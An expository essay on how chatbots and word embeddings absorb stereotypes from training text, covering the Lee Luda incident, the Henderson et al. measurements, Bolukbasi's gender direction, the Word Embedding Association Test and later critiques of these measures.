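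In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) of Google trained a recurrent neural network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The network learned to predict each sentence from the one before it. Subtitles don't show who is speaking, so the researchers treated every sentence as a reply to the previous one, even though the same character might have spoken both.

This is the system whose bleak remarks had impressed journalists. When a user asked what was immoral, it answered, "the fact that you have a child". When the user pressed it for a definition of morality, it said it didn't have ethics, and when told to be moral, it replied, "be a man!" In another conversation it said the purpose of life was "to serve the greater good".

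The program's answers were too inconsistent to amount to an outlook. It called itself a lawyer when asked about its job and a doctor when asked what it did. Vinyals and Le expected this, because predicting the next sentence is a different goal from the ones people have when they talk, and nothing in the training held the program to one character. In a film, the line about having a child might be an accusation in a quarrel, but the program learned from millions of such lines without the plots that gave them context.

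Merity had supposed that the program was more or less quoting films. Vinyals and Le argued that it did not just look up answers, because most of the questions they printed were absent from the training data. But the answers could still have been lines from films. Another reply in the conversation about morality, "you're not a cop", sounds like one.

The researchers also trained a smaller network of the same kind on chats from a computer helpdesk. The network asked users which operating system they had, walked them through repairs and wished one of them a nice night. The choice of text clearly determined how polite the program was. It is unknown whether the text also determined anything deeper, because the published helpdesk conversations never touch on morality.

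### Measuring the text and the replies

The cases so far rest on a few memorable replies, but Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, ran two programs on four collections of conversation that researchers commonly used to train chatbots: posts from Twitter, political discussions on the forum site Reddit, film dialogue, and technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. One program scored the text from 0 to 3 for slanted wording, and the other flagged hate speech and offensive language.

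The researchers then trained two neural chatbots, HRED and VHRED, on the Twitter collection and had them reply to tweets held back from training. Each chatbot generated replies both by beam search, which looks for the most probable reply as a whole, and by sampling, which chooses words at random, with more probable words chosen more often.

| Text | Bias score (0–3) | Hate speech | Offensive language |
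|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.155 | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Reddit politics | 0.146 | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Film dialogue | 0.162 | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Ubuntu support | 0.068 | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED, beam search | 0.09 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| VHRED, beam search | 0.144 | 0.06% | 0.48% |
| HRED, sampling | 0.20 | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED, sampling | 0.216 | 0.47% | 3.60% |

When they generated replies by sampling, the chatbots produced hate speech and offensive language at close to the rate in the tweets they had learned from. The messages they answered were ordinary tweets, so nobody was baiting them. This is what we would expect if chatbots pick up prejudice from their training data, and it is better evidence of that than anything that survives from Tay.

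But the same HRED network produced only 38 replies flagged as hate speech under beam search, compared with 4,889 under sampling. Abuse may make up a steady share of all replies without being the most likely reply to any particular message, so a program that always looks for the most likely reply will seldom produce it. The network had learned the abuse in both cases, but its designers could largely decide whether users saw it, which fits Narayanan's advice to control how a system acts on what it has learned.

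The share of hate speech in Reddit politics was more than 150 times that in Ubuntu support, so the choice of corpus matters a great deal. But people asking for help with software have little reason to mention ethnic groups, and a chatbot trained on their messages would be poorly suited to general conversation. Film dialogue had about as much hate speech as Twitter, even though professionals write it and studios approve it.

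The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparisons. The software mistook "killing a process", a common phrase in computing, for hate speech, so the researchers corrected the Ubuntu figure. It probably made less obvious mistakes elsewhere. Henderson and colleagues also state that Tay's slurs had been present in its training data, but their source is Neff and Nagy, who studied how users saw Tay, not the data it was trained on.

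### Lee Luda

The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab built the chatbot Lee Luda from people's private messages rather than from public tweets, which people often write for effect. Lee Luda posed as a 20-year-old student. Scatter Lab released it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, and more than 750,000 people used it.

Luda soon called lesbians "disgusting", used a racial slur for Black people and, when asked about trans people, replied, "Yuck, I really hate them", according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). Scatter Lab suspended the service on 11 January 2021. Later that week, the company said it would discard Luda's database and algorithms, The Korea Times (2021) reported.

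Some people blamed the users, as they had with Tay. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* described the chatbot as "effectively hijacked". Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, told The Asia Business Daily that the company had fully expected people to treat Luda in unacceptable ways, and that a keyword list could not block every inappropriate conversation.

This is fair for one of the complaints, since some men did manipulate Luda into sexual conversations. But a plain question could be enough to produce one of the remarks about minorities. In one example from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, a user asked Luda about LGBTQ people and its reply expressed disgust.

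South Korea's privacy regulator established where Luda's words came from. *South Korea*, an account of the regulator's ruling by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people. The users had sent these messages on KakaoTalk, the country's leading messaging app, and Scatter Lab had obtained them through two of its earlier apps. The company put another 100 million messages, all from women in their twenties, into a database, and Luda replied by selecting one of those. The regulator ruled that the users had not given proper consent. They didn't know their messages would be used for a chatbot, so they can hardly have been trying to corrupt it.

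When Luda expressed disgust, it was apparently repeating a sentence that a young woman had once typed to someone she knew. She may not have been writing about a minority. The AI Incident Database gives the reply as "I hate it [LGBTQ], it's disgusting", and the brackets show that somebody added the target, so the original sentence could have been about a film or food. Tay's "It was made up" may likewise not have been about the Holocaust originally.

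The racial slur can't be explained that way, since the word must have been in the stored message. Luda was also hostile about several different minorities, which is suspicious. In a blog post quoted in Daum's *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, Scatter Lab said its program found the best response for the context. If people in the training messages often reacted with disgust when gay or trans people came up, the model would have learned that disgust was a fitting response. However, journalists naturally reported the worst replies, and there is no published figure for how often Luda answered questions about minorities kindly.

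A supporter of the data-selection reading can point to Scatter Lab's carelessness. Luda sometimes replied with people's names, addresses and even bank account numbers, so the company had evidently not cleaned its data well. Choosing the writers by age and sex did not make up for that. Microsoft had found that its best-behaved users in China were mostly young women, but Luda still used a slur even though Scatter Lab took all of its replies from young women.

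Scatter Lab changed the data when it brought Luda back in 2022. The new version also used a generative model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, and the company had added software to detect abuse and penalties for users who misbehaved.

### Who supplied the offending text

Only some of Tay's tweets clearly count as the result of an attack, namely those in which trolls supplied the wording. The men who steered Luda towards sex only prompted the chatbot, and its replies were already in the database.

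Watson's swearing and the film program's remarks about morality came from chosen sources, although Wikipedia makes this less certain for Watson. Luda's slur came from ordinary conversation, as did the abuse that Henderson and colleagues measured in chatbots trained on Twitter, if Twitter counts as ordinary conversation. XiaoIce can't be classified because Microsoft published no offensive replies to trace.

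Whether better-chosen data would have solved the problem depends partly on what the system was for. IBM could delete Urban Dictionary because its system answered factual questions, and later helped with diagnosis in hospitals, and neither task required slang. Scatter Lab was selling a chatbot that talked like a friend who was a real student, which it could not have built from an encyclopedia or helpdesk conversations. It needed examples of how young people talk in private. To remove the contempt, it would then have had to search 100 million messages, some of which were offensive only as answers to particular questions.

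## How word embeddings take up gender and racial stereotypes from text

A word embedding is a table, computed from a corpus, with one row of numbers for each word. Other programs use the table without the original text. By 2016 researchers were trying out embeddings in web search, in software that reads CVs and in programs that classify the mood of a text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues noted. If a row reflects a stereotype, nobody can trace it to a particular sentence in the corpus. Scatter Lab, by contrast, could in principle have found and deleted Lee Luda's slur, because it was a message in a database.

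### From text to vectors

Training begins with a program sliding a window, a few words wide, along the text. At each position, it pairs the middle word with the words around it. "The nurse said she was tired" yields pairs such as "nurse" and "said", and "nurse" and "she". The program does not work out the sentence's grammar or whether "she" refers to the nurse.

Word2vec, the Google method behind the Google News embedding, learns by prediction. In its skip-gram version, which *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) describes, the program takes the middle word and tries to predict one of its neighbours. Every word starts with random numbers. Whenever a real pair turns up in the window, the program also draws a few words at random as noise, and then adjusts the vectors slightly to raise a score. For a word w, its real neighbour c and the noise words n, *Matrix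 Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (2016) gives the score as

log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(−w · n)

The dot product w · c multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The score rises as w points more in the direction of c and away from the noise words. Words that appear near the same words get the same adjustments in training, so their vectors end up pointing in similar directions.

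Caliskan and colleagues tested an embedding made with GloVe, a method developed at Stanford. GloVe counts how often each word occurs near every other word in the whole corpus, then fits vectors to the logarithms of those counts.

The two methods have more in common than this suggests. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) describes both as ways of factorising a table, which means finding short vectors whose dot products reproduce the table's entries. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that the table behind skip-gram contains the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of words. *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) gives the definition:

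PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of all pairs that consist of w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares for each word on its own. PMI is zero if the two words occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often and negative if less often. With one noise word for each real pair, the best possible vectors have dot products equal to the PMI. Using more noise words subtracts the same constant from every dot product.

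Actual word vectors can't match the table exactly. A pair of words that never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity, which no dot product can equal. The GloVe embedding also has only 300 numbers for each of its 2.2 million different words and word forms, far too few to reproduce the whole table. Fitting the table with so few numbers gives similar vectors to words with similar rows. A word can therefore end up near "she" without ever having appeared beside it. If "midwife" appears near most of the same words as "nurse", its vector will be close to the vector for "nurse", and so to the vectors near "nurse".

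This compression also strengthens associations that are weak in the raw co-occurrence counts. Caliskan and colleagues mention pilot experiments in which raw counts gave much weaker results than vectors.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the window produces 1,000,000 pairs from a small corpus. "She" accounts for 10,000 of them, "he" for 20,000, and "nurse" and "engineer" for 1,000 each. By chance alone, "nurse" and "engineer" would each appear with "she" 10 times (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01) and with "he" 20 times.

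| Pair (invented counts) | Expected by chance | Counted | Counted ÷ expected | PMI (log to base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 10 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| nurse, he | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | −1 |
| engineer, she | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| engineer, he | 20 | 40 | 2 | 1 |

"Nurse" appears near "she" exactly as often as "engineer" appears near "he", but the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is higher for "nurse" and "she" because "she" is less common than "he" in this corpus.

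Each word now gets a vector of two numbers, with "she" at (1, 0) and "he" at (0, 1). For the dot products to match the PMI figures, "nurse" must be at (2, −1) and "engineer" at (−1, 1). The dot product of "nurse" and "she", for example, is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so only direction matters. The vector for "nurse" has a length of √5, so its similarity is 2/√5, or 0.89, to "she" and −0.45 to "he". "Engineer" has a similarity of −0.71 to "she" and 0.71 to "he". These differences reflect how often the words appeared together in the text.

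The imbalance enters a real embedding in the same way, but the gaps are far smaller. "Nurse" and "engineer" share many neighbouring words, such as "qualified" and "salary", and "she" and "he" share even more, so most of their 300 numbers represent what they have in common.

### The gender direction

Differences between vectors carry information too. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" often gives a result whose nearest word is "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this with a simplified model in which each word has a set of two-way attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not royal. Each attribute independently affects how likely the word is to appear near other words. These effects multiply as probabilities, so they add once PMI takes the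 logarithm. The step from "man" to "woman" is then the same as the step from "king" to "queen", because both change only the gender attribute.

The model agrees well with word counts from Wikipedia. It does not require an attribute to be part of a word's definition. If "nurse" appears near feminine words only because writers usually have women in mind, the arithmetic works the same way as it does for "queen", which is feminine by definition.

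Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for this step in the Google News embedding, using 26,377 of its more common lower-case words and phrases. They took ten pairs that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and calculated the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The ten differences were not quite parallel, partly because some of the words have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation, and "grandfather" is also a verb for exempting an old arrangement from a new regulation. But principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main direction of variation in a set of vectors, showed that one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. The researchers called this the gender direction, g. Ten random vectors would have no such dominant direction.

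"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" ranked occupations along the line from "he" to "she" in a word embedding, leaving out words like "businesswoman" whose spelling indicates gender. The six occupations closest to the "she" end were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser. The six closest to the "he" end were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain and architect, and "boss" was in the top twelve.

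To measure the typical case rather than these extremes, the researchers averaged the absolute value of the cosine between the gender direction g and each of 327 occupation words, and got 0.08. They took this to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component. That reading is generous, because a random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05. The average occupation leans only a little more than it would by chance, though a minority lean a lot.

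The embedding's gender leanings for occupations only partly match the stereotypes people describe when asked. Ten US crowdworkers, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their judgements had a moderate rank correlation of 0.51 with the embedding. The leanings are quite stable from one embedding to another. When the researchers repeated the ranking in a GloVe embedding trained on a web crawl, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81.

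In another, less discussed experiment, the researchers asked crowdworkers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". They kept the 50 most popular male and the 50 most popular female suggestions of each kind, and checked whether each word lay closer to "she" or to "he" in the embedding. This gave the expected gender for 92 per cent of the words gendered by definition and 89 per cent of those gendered by stereotype. Using "Mary" and "John" instead gave the expected gender for 75 per cent of the first group and 87 per cent of the second. The embedding had therefore picked up gender stereotypes about as reliably as it had picked up gender that is part of a word's definition.

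Gender also affects how words relate to each other when neither of them mentions it. On a line from "football" to "softball", a sport that many American women play, "receptionist" and "waitress" were among the five occupations nearest the softball end. To find out how much of this came from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted from each vector its component along g, rescaled what was left to length 1, and recalculated the similarity:

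β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w′ · v′) ] / (w · v)

Here w and v are the original vectors, and w′ and v′ are the same vectors with the gender component removed. For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67 per cent, so removing the gender component removed about two thirds of their similarity. For "pitcher" and "softball", it was −1 per cent, as one would hope, since pitcher is a position in softball.

### Analogies

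The analogy in the Bolukbasi paper's title comes from the same kind of vector arithmetic that matches "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen". In the Google News embedding, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". The same method produces the analogy "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse".

A single startling example may be a fluke, so the researchers had a program generate analogies for "she" and "he" in bulk. It gave every pair of words x and y the score

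S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y), if x and y lie no more than a distance of 1 apart, and 0 otherwise

A high score means that the step from y to x is nearly parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The limit on distance keeps the two words related in meaning. Without it, the best partner for the great majority of words is "her", because "her" is much more feminine than almost any other word.

Ten crowdworkers then judged whether each of the top 150 pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least five of the ten rated 72 pairs as appropriate, including queen and king, convent and monastery, and ovarian cancer and prostate cancer. At least five saw a stereotype in 29 pairs (19 per cent), including sewing and carpentry, nurse and surgeon, and cupcakes and pizzas.

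These proportions are less dramatic than the paper's title. Most of the gender analogies the program produced were sensible or merely odd, and critics later questioned whether such analogies are a fair way to show bias. But the same formula produced both the 29 stereotyped analogies and the 72 sensible ones, and it took crowdworkers to tell them apart.

The paper covers race only briefly. The researchers ranked occupations along the direction from "whites" to "minorities". The occupations nearest "whites" were parliamentarian, advocate, deputy, chancellor, legislator and lawyer, and those at the other end were butler, footballer, socialite and crooner. The researchers collected no ratings for these and left the measurement of racial bias to future work. Caliskan and colleagues later measured it with a test that does not require finding a direction first.

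### The Word Embedding Association Test

They modeled their method on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. A person sorts words as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In another round, flowers are paired with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Most people are much faster with the first pairing, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly the person associates flowers with pleasantness.

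The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It needs two sets of target words of equal size, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

In the invented example, if A contains only "she" and B contains only "he", "nurse" scores 0.89 − (−0.45) = 1.34 and "engineer" scores −0.71 − 0.71, or about −1.41. The test uses longer lists because single words are unreliable. Many have several meanings, which an embedding combines into one vector.

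The effect size compares the two sets of target words:

d = [ (mean of s(x, A, B) over X) − (mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) ] / (standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y)

The effect size d has a maximum of 2. Because it is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how far apart they are. If every flower were only slightly more pleasant than every insect, and the flowers barely differed from one another, d would still be close to 2. It is also purely relative, so a high value for two groups of names does not mean that either group lies near the unpleasant words.

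To find out whether chance could produce the result, Caliskan and colleagues use a permutation test. They first compute the total difference between the sets,

s(X, Y, A, B) = (sum of s(x, A, B) over X) − (sum of s(y, A, B) over Y)

Then they pool the target words and divide them in half in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger total than the original one. If flowers and insects did not differ, a random half of the pooled words would often give a total as large as the flowers did.

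Two sets of eight words can be redivided into equal sets in 12,870 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all quickly. Two sets of 25 can be redivided in about 126 trillion ways. According to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, the researchers therefore drew 100,000 divisions at random, fitted a bell curve to the totals and calculated the p-value from the curve's tail. They report a p-value below one in ten million for flowers and insects. That figure depends on the totals following a bell curve, because 100,000 draws could not show anything so rare directly. The conclusion that flowers and insects differ would hold even if the p-value were much larger.

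### What the test found

Caliskan and colleagues used the largest embedding that GloVe's developers had published, built from the web crawl with a ten-word window. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies. Both choices made it harder to get the result they expected by picking convenient material.

The first tests covered associations that nobody finds objectionable. Flowers were rated more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50, and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, with an effect size of 1.53. These results served as a control, because a method that missed such common preferences would be useless for detecting subtler ones. They are also a little surprising, since the program used only information about which words appear near each other.

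The researchers then applied the same formula to people's names. They also repeated every test on the Google News embedding. The table gives the effect sizes from the original studies of people and from the GloVe and Google News embeddings.

| Comparison | People (IAT) | Web crawl (GloVe) | Google News (word2vec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
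| Instruments / weapons, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European-American / African-American names, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male / female names, career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths / arts, male / female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts, male / female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical illness, temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
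| Young / old people's names, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The researchers warn against comparing the IAT and WEAT results directly, because the spread in the IAT is among people and the spread in the WEAT is among words. The fourth row therefore does not show that the web is more sexist than people are. The effect runs in the same direction in both columns in all but one case.

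The career result is based on short lists of words. Eight male names, such as John and Paul, were closer to words like "salary" and "office", while eight female names, such as Amy and Joan, were closer to words like "wedding" and "home".

For the race test, the researchers had to drop some of the African-American names in the original study because they were too rare in the crawl, and they removed the same number of European-American names at random. The rarity of the dropped names reflects a skew in who gets written about, which a better sample might correct. The remaining names, 32 in each group, were common enough to have usable vectors and still produced an effect size of 1.41.

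In a draft paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) also tested names from a hiring experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name. Applicants with European-American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview than those with African-American names. In the GloVe embedding, the European-American names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words. The draft treated this closeness as a stand-in for an interview invitation. The published paper is more careful and offers the result as added support for the idea that implicit bias helps to explain what employers did. This support is indirect, since no employer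 in the experiment used an embedding.

The results replicated unevenly on Google News. The gender effects hardly changed, but the race effect fell from 1.41 to 0.58 and the age effect vanished. Caliskan and colleagues point out that this corpus is much smaller, at about 100 billion words, so rare names have noisier vectors. That is plausible, because the tests that weakened all rely on names, and the results for common male and female names held up. Another possibility is that professional journalists write about Black Americans with less hostility than people on the web at large, which would fit the data-selection reading. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because corpus size, kind of writing and training method all changed together.

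### Jobs, names and translated pronouns

The researchers then tested how closely the embedding's associations matched the facts. They modified the WEAT to score single words, dividing s(w, A, B) by the standard deviation of w's similarities to all the attribute words. They applied it to 50 occupations, with male and female words as the attributes. Job titles in government statistics often have several words, but the embedding contained only single words, so the researchers shortened titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out occupations that could not be shortened. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job.

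They did the same with 50 first names that both men and women use, such as Kelly, Tracy and Jordan. How strongly a name was associated with female words correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 census. The lower figure may reflect the age of the census data.

The embedding therefore reflects the labour market fairly accurately, at least in how it ranks jobs. Its correlation with the labour statistics is stronger than the 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found between an embedding and people's ideas of stereotypes, but the two studies used different embeddings, lists of jobs and types of correlation, so the difference means little.

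A program can learn from accurate data and still be wrong about an individual. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". When Caliskan and colleagues gave Google Translate two Turkish sentences saying that someone is a doctor and someone is a nurse, it returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." It did the same with Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. The English translation needs a pronoun, and a program that always picks the likelier one will treat every nurse as a woman because most nurses are women.

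### Where a stereotype could have been stopped

Narayanan's point that algorithms cannot tell a prejudice from any other association holds at every stage of this procedure. Each time two words appear together within the window, their count goes up by one, whatever the sentence is about. The 40 invented co-occurrences of "nurse" and "she" could come from reports about a hospital where most of the nurses are women or from jokes about nurses in old comedies, and the PMI would be 2 in both cases. The fitting step then reduces the error over a table with trillions of cells, applying the same rule to the cell for "nurse" and "she" as to the cell for "rose" and "lovely".

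The test also treats the two associations alike. It takes a reader who knows some American history to see the 1.50 for flowers as harmless and the 1.41 for names as prejudice. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues made this point central to their draft. In their terms, bias "is the regularities discovered", and prejudice is bias that people can identify only by its harmful consequences. They concluded that no algorithm could remove prejudice without help from someone who knows the society concerned.

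The Bolukbasi paper found that words gendered by definition, such as "sister", occupy a different region of the embedding from other words. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart with about 95 per cent accuracy when both kinds were weighted equally, but the researchers had to train it on 218 gendered words that they had picked by hand with the help of a dictionary. The classifier can tell that "nurse" is not gendered by definition, but not whether the association of nurses with women is a fact, an insult or some of each.

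The individual associations in a word embedding come from the corpus. People choose the corpus, the width of the window and the words to test, but none of those choices specifies that "Amy" goes with "wedding". Tom Welsh, commenting on Narayanan's post on the Princeton CITP blog, suspected that if researchers had built the embedding space themselves, any prejudice in it came from their own minds. Another commenter replied that the bias had to come from the corpus, because the algorithm has no built-in notion of similar meaning and leaves its makers little room for their preconceptions.

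This gives some support to both readings. It supports the inheritance reading because embeddings can pick up stereotypes without a troll, a careless engineer or an offensive sentence. "The nurse said she was tired" is blameless, and a blocklist like those people recommended for Tay would let it through, along with the millions of similar sentences that together make up the pattern.

Deleting the sentences might not work either. Korchinski and colleagues point to earlier work in which analogies survived even after researchers removed every co-occurrence of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart, such as "king" with "queen". The other words that each one appears with also provide evidence of the relation. That experiment did not involve occupations, but the same should hold for a corpus in which "nurse" and "she" never appear together.

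Training would reproduce the patterns of a corpus without stereotypes just as faithfully. If "nurse" appeared near "she" and "he" at chance rates, and the other words around it were equally balanced, its embedding would show no gender gap. The association comes from the text, so this mechanism explains how stereotypes get into embeddings, but it leaves open whether people could find or assemble a large body of useful text without them.

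### How the researchers read their results

Caliskan and colleagues concluded that ordinary text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", and that machine learning picks these up along with everything else. They stressed that they had reproduced every association they tried, and raised the possibility that the statistics of language contain all implicit human biases. This goes well beyond the evidence, as they partly acknowledged by calling it a possibility. They had tried eight published IATs, chosen partly because suitable word lists existed, and one of the eight failed in the second embedding. The people who wrote the text in the web crawl are also not a representative sample of humanity. The researchers say that such corpora represent no single population, and in the draft they suspected that theirs was disproportionately American.

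They also suggested that if a program can acquire a prejudice from word patterns alone, children might too. They proposed this as a null hypothesis, an explanation to rule out before turning to more elaborate accounts of how prejudice passes from one generation to the next. This is a reasonable starting point, but the experiments show only that the information is in the text, not that people learn it that way. People also hear far fewer words than the 840 billion in the web crawl.

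The researchers made stronger claims in interviews than in *Science*. Within days of publication, Caliskan told Popular Science (*Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*) that AI trained on human language is "going to necessarily imbibe these biases". Bryson went further in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Computer Science*, saying the work showed some of the reasons why AI can't be better than human intelligence, "because it's bounded by us". The results don't support such a limit. They concern the associations in one component, and the paper recommends surrounding such components with explicit rules of conduct, which would be pointless if a system could never behave better than the text it learned from.

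Narayanan's earlier advice, which he repeated in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, fits the evidence better. He recommended leaving the associations in place and deciding explicitly what a system may do with them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues drew the opposite practical lesson from similar findings and altered the vectors themselves. They answered the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, and that society should be corrected instead, by arguing that software should at least not make matters worse. They gave the example of a hypothetical search for a computer science student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory listed 127 students on nearly identical pages. If the search engine used an embedding in which "John" is closer to "computer programmer" than "Mary" is, it would rank John's page above Mary's solely because of their names.

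The two groups disagreed about the remedy, but both thought from the outset that the embeddings had inherited the flaw from society, and neither treated Google News or the web crawl as a bad choice of text. Neither group trained an embedding on text chosen to be less stereotyped to see whether the associations would shrink.

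## Disputes over what the embedding tests measured

The evidence from 2016 and 2017 rests on small differences between cosine similarities. From 2019 onwards, other researchers examined the tests and found that they could indicate a stereotype that wasn't there, or get the size or even the direction of a real one wrong.

### Why a woman could never be a doctor

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, looked at the code behind the famous analogies. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to X", the usual program picks the word d with the highest value of

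cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, doctor)

The analogy program searches the whole vocabulary except the three words in the question. This exclusion makes sense for the puzzles the program was meant to solve, such as "man is to king as woman is to X". But it also means that the program could not have answered "doctor" when that word was in the question, whatever the embedding contained.

Nissim and colleagues tested the Google News embedding without the rule that excludes the query's own words from the answers. For "man is to doctor as woman is to", the result was "doctor", and for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", it was "computer programmer". With the rule in place, the results were "gynecologist" and "homemaker". The well-known answer "nurse" came from a query that used "he" and "she" instead of "man" and "woman".

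The change follows from the formula, whose last term is 1 for the word "doctor" itself, the highest value a cosine can have. Another word can score higher only if it leans towards "woman" strongly enough to make up for being less similar to "doctor". Suppose, using invented numbers, that "doctor" has a similarity of 0.25 to "woman" and 0.30 to "man", that "nurse" has 0.40 and 0.25, and that the two jobs have a similarity of 0.60. "Doctor" then scores 0.25 − 0.30 + 1 = 0.95, and "nurse" scores 0.40 − 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.75. The program answers "doctor", even though "doctor" is closer to "man" and "nurse" is closer to "woman" in this embedding.

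The unrestricted answer doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased. When Nissim and colleagues let the program answer with input words, its accuracy on a standard set of analogies with known answers fell from 74 to 21 per cent, mostly because it repeated one of those words. It answered that man is to king as woman is to king, although the same embedding gives "queen" when input words are excluded.

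The formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to generate analogies in bulk also cannot pair a word with itself, because it scores the difference between two words and a pair such as "doctor" and "doctor" always gets zero. The results also depend on the settings, and there is no correct answer to check those against. For "man is to doctor", the original settings give "midwife". Tightening the distance limit from 1 to 0.8 gives "doctors", and doubling the vocabulary to 100,000 words gives "gynecologist". The crowdworkers who judged the pairs also had instructions that listed doctor and nurse as an example of a stereotype.

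Researchers also choose which answers to publish. A 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues took its title from the analogy "Black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police". Nissim and colleagues found that Manzini's team had accidentally run the query backwards, and that the actual result was "Caucasian is to criminal as Black is to police". When Nissim's team tried to reproduce a later version of the paper, they found one of its published answers about 7,000th in the program's list.

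Nissim and colleagues still believed that embeddings encode human biases, and objected only to using analogies to find them. Their criticism doesn't apply to the ranking of occupations along the gender direction, since that ranking doesn't involve searching for a fourth word to complete an analogy.

### Word choice and word frequency in the WEAT

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) doesn't use analogies, but *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proved that it has other weaknesses.

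One comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If each set of target words contains a single word, with association scores s₁ and s₂, the standard deviation is half the distance between them. The effect size is then

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

When the test compares only two words, one in each set, it gives the maximum effect size however small the difference between them. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had a p-value of zero. The p-value can't show whether such a result is due to chance, because two words can be divided into two sets in only two ways.

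This case is contrived. The shortest target lists in the original WEAT had six words each, and the main race test had 32 names in each group. With lists of these lengths, the standard deviation reflects the spread of many words, and no single choice can reverse the result so easily.

The other weakness is more serious because it also affects long lists. Suppose a word is associated equally with "he" and "she" in the corpus. In an ideal skip-gram embedding, its dot products with their two vectors are then equal. But the WEAT uses cosines, which divide the dot products by the vectors' lengths, and a vector's length depends on how common its word is. If "he" is more common than "she", the two cosines differ, and a neutral word appears gendered. Subtracting the scores of one set of target words from those of the other cancels some of this error, but not if one set is closer to the attribute words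 in general.

Ethayarajh and colleagues thought the problem would usually go unnoticed for gender, since pairs like "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora. The pronouns "he" and "she" are not equally common, however. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues counted 11.8 million uses of "he" in English Wikipedia and 3.5 million of "she".

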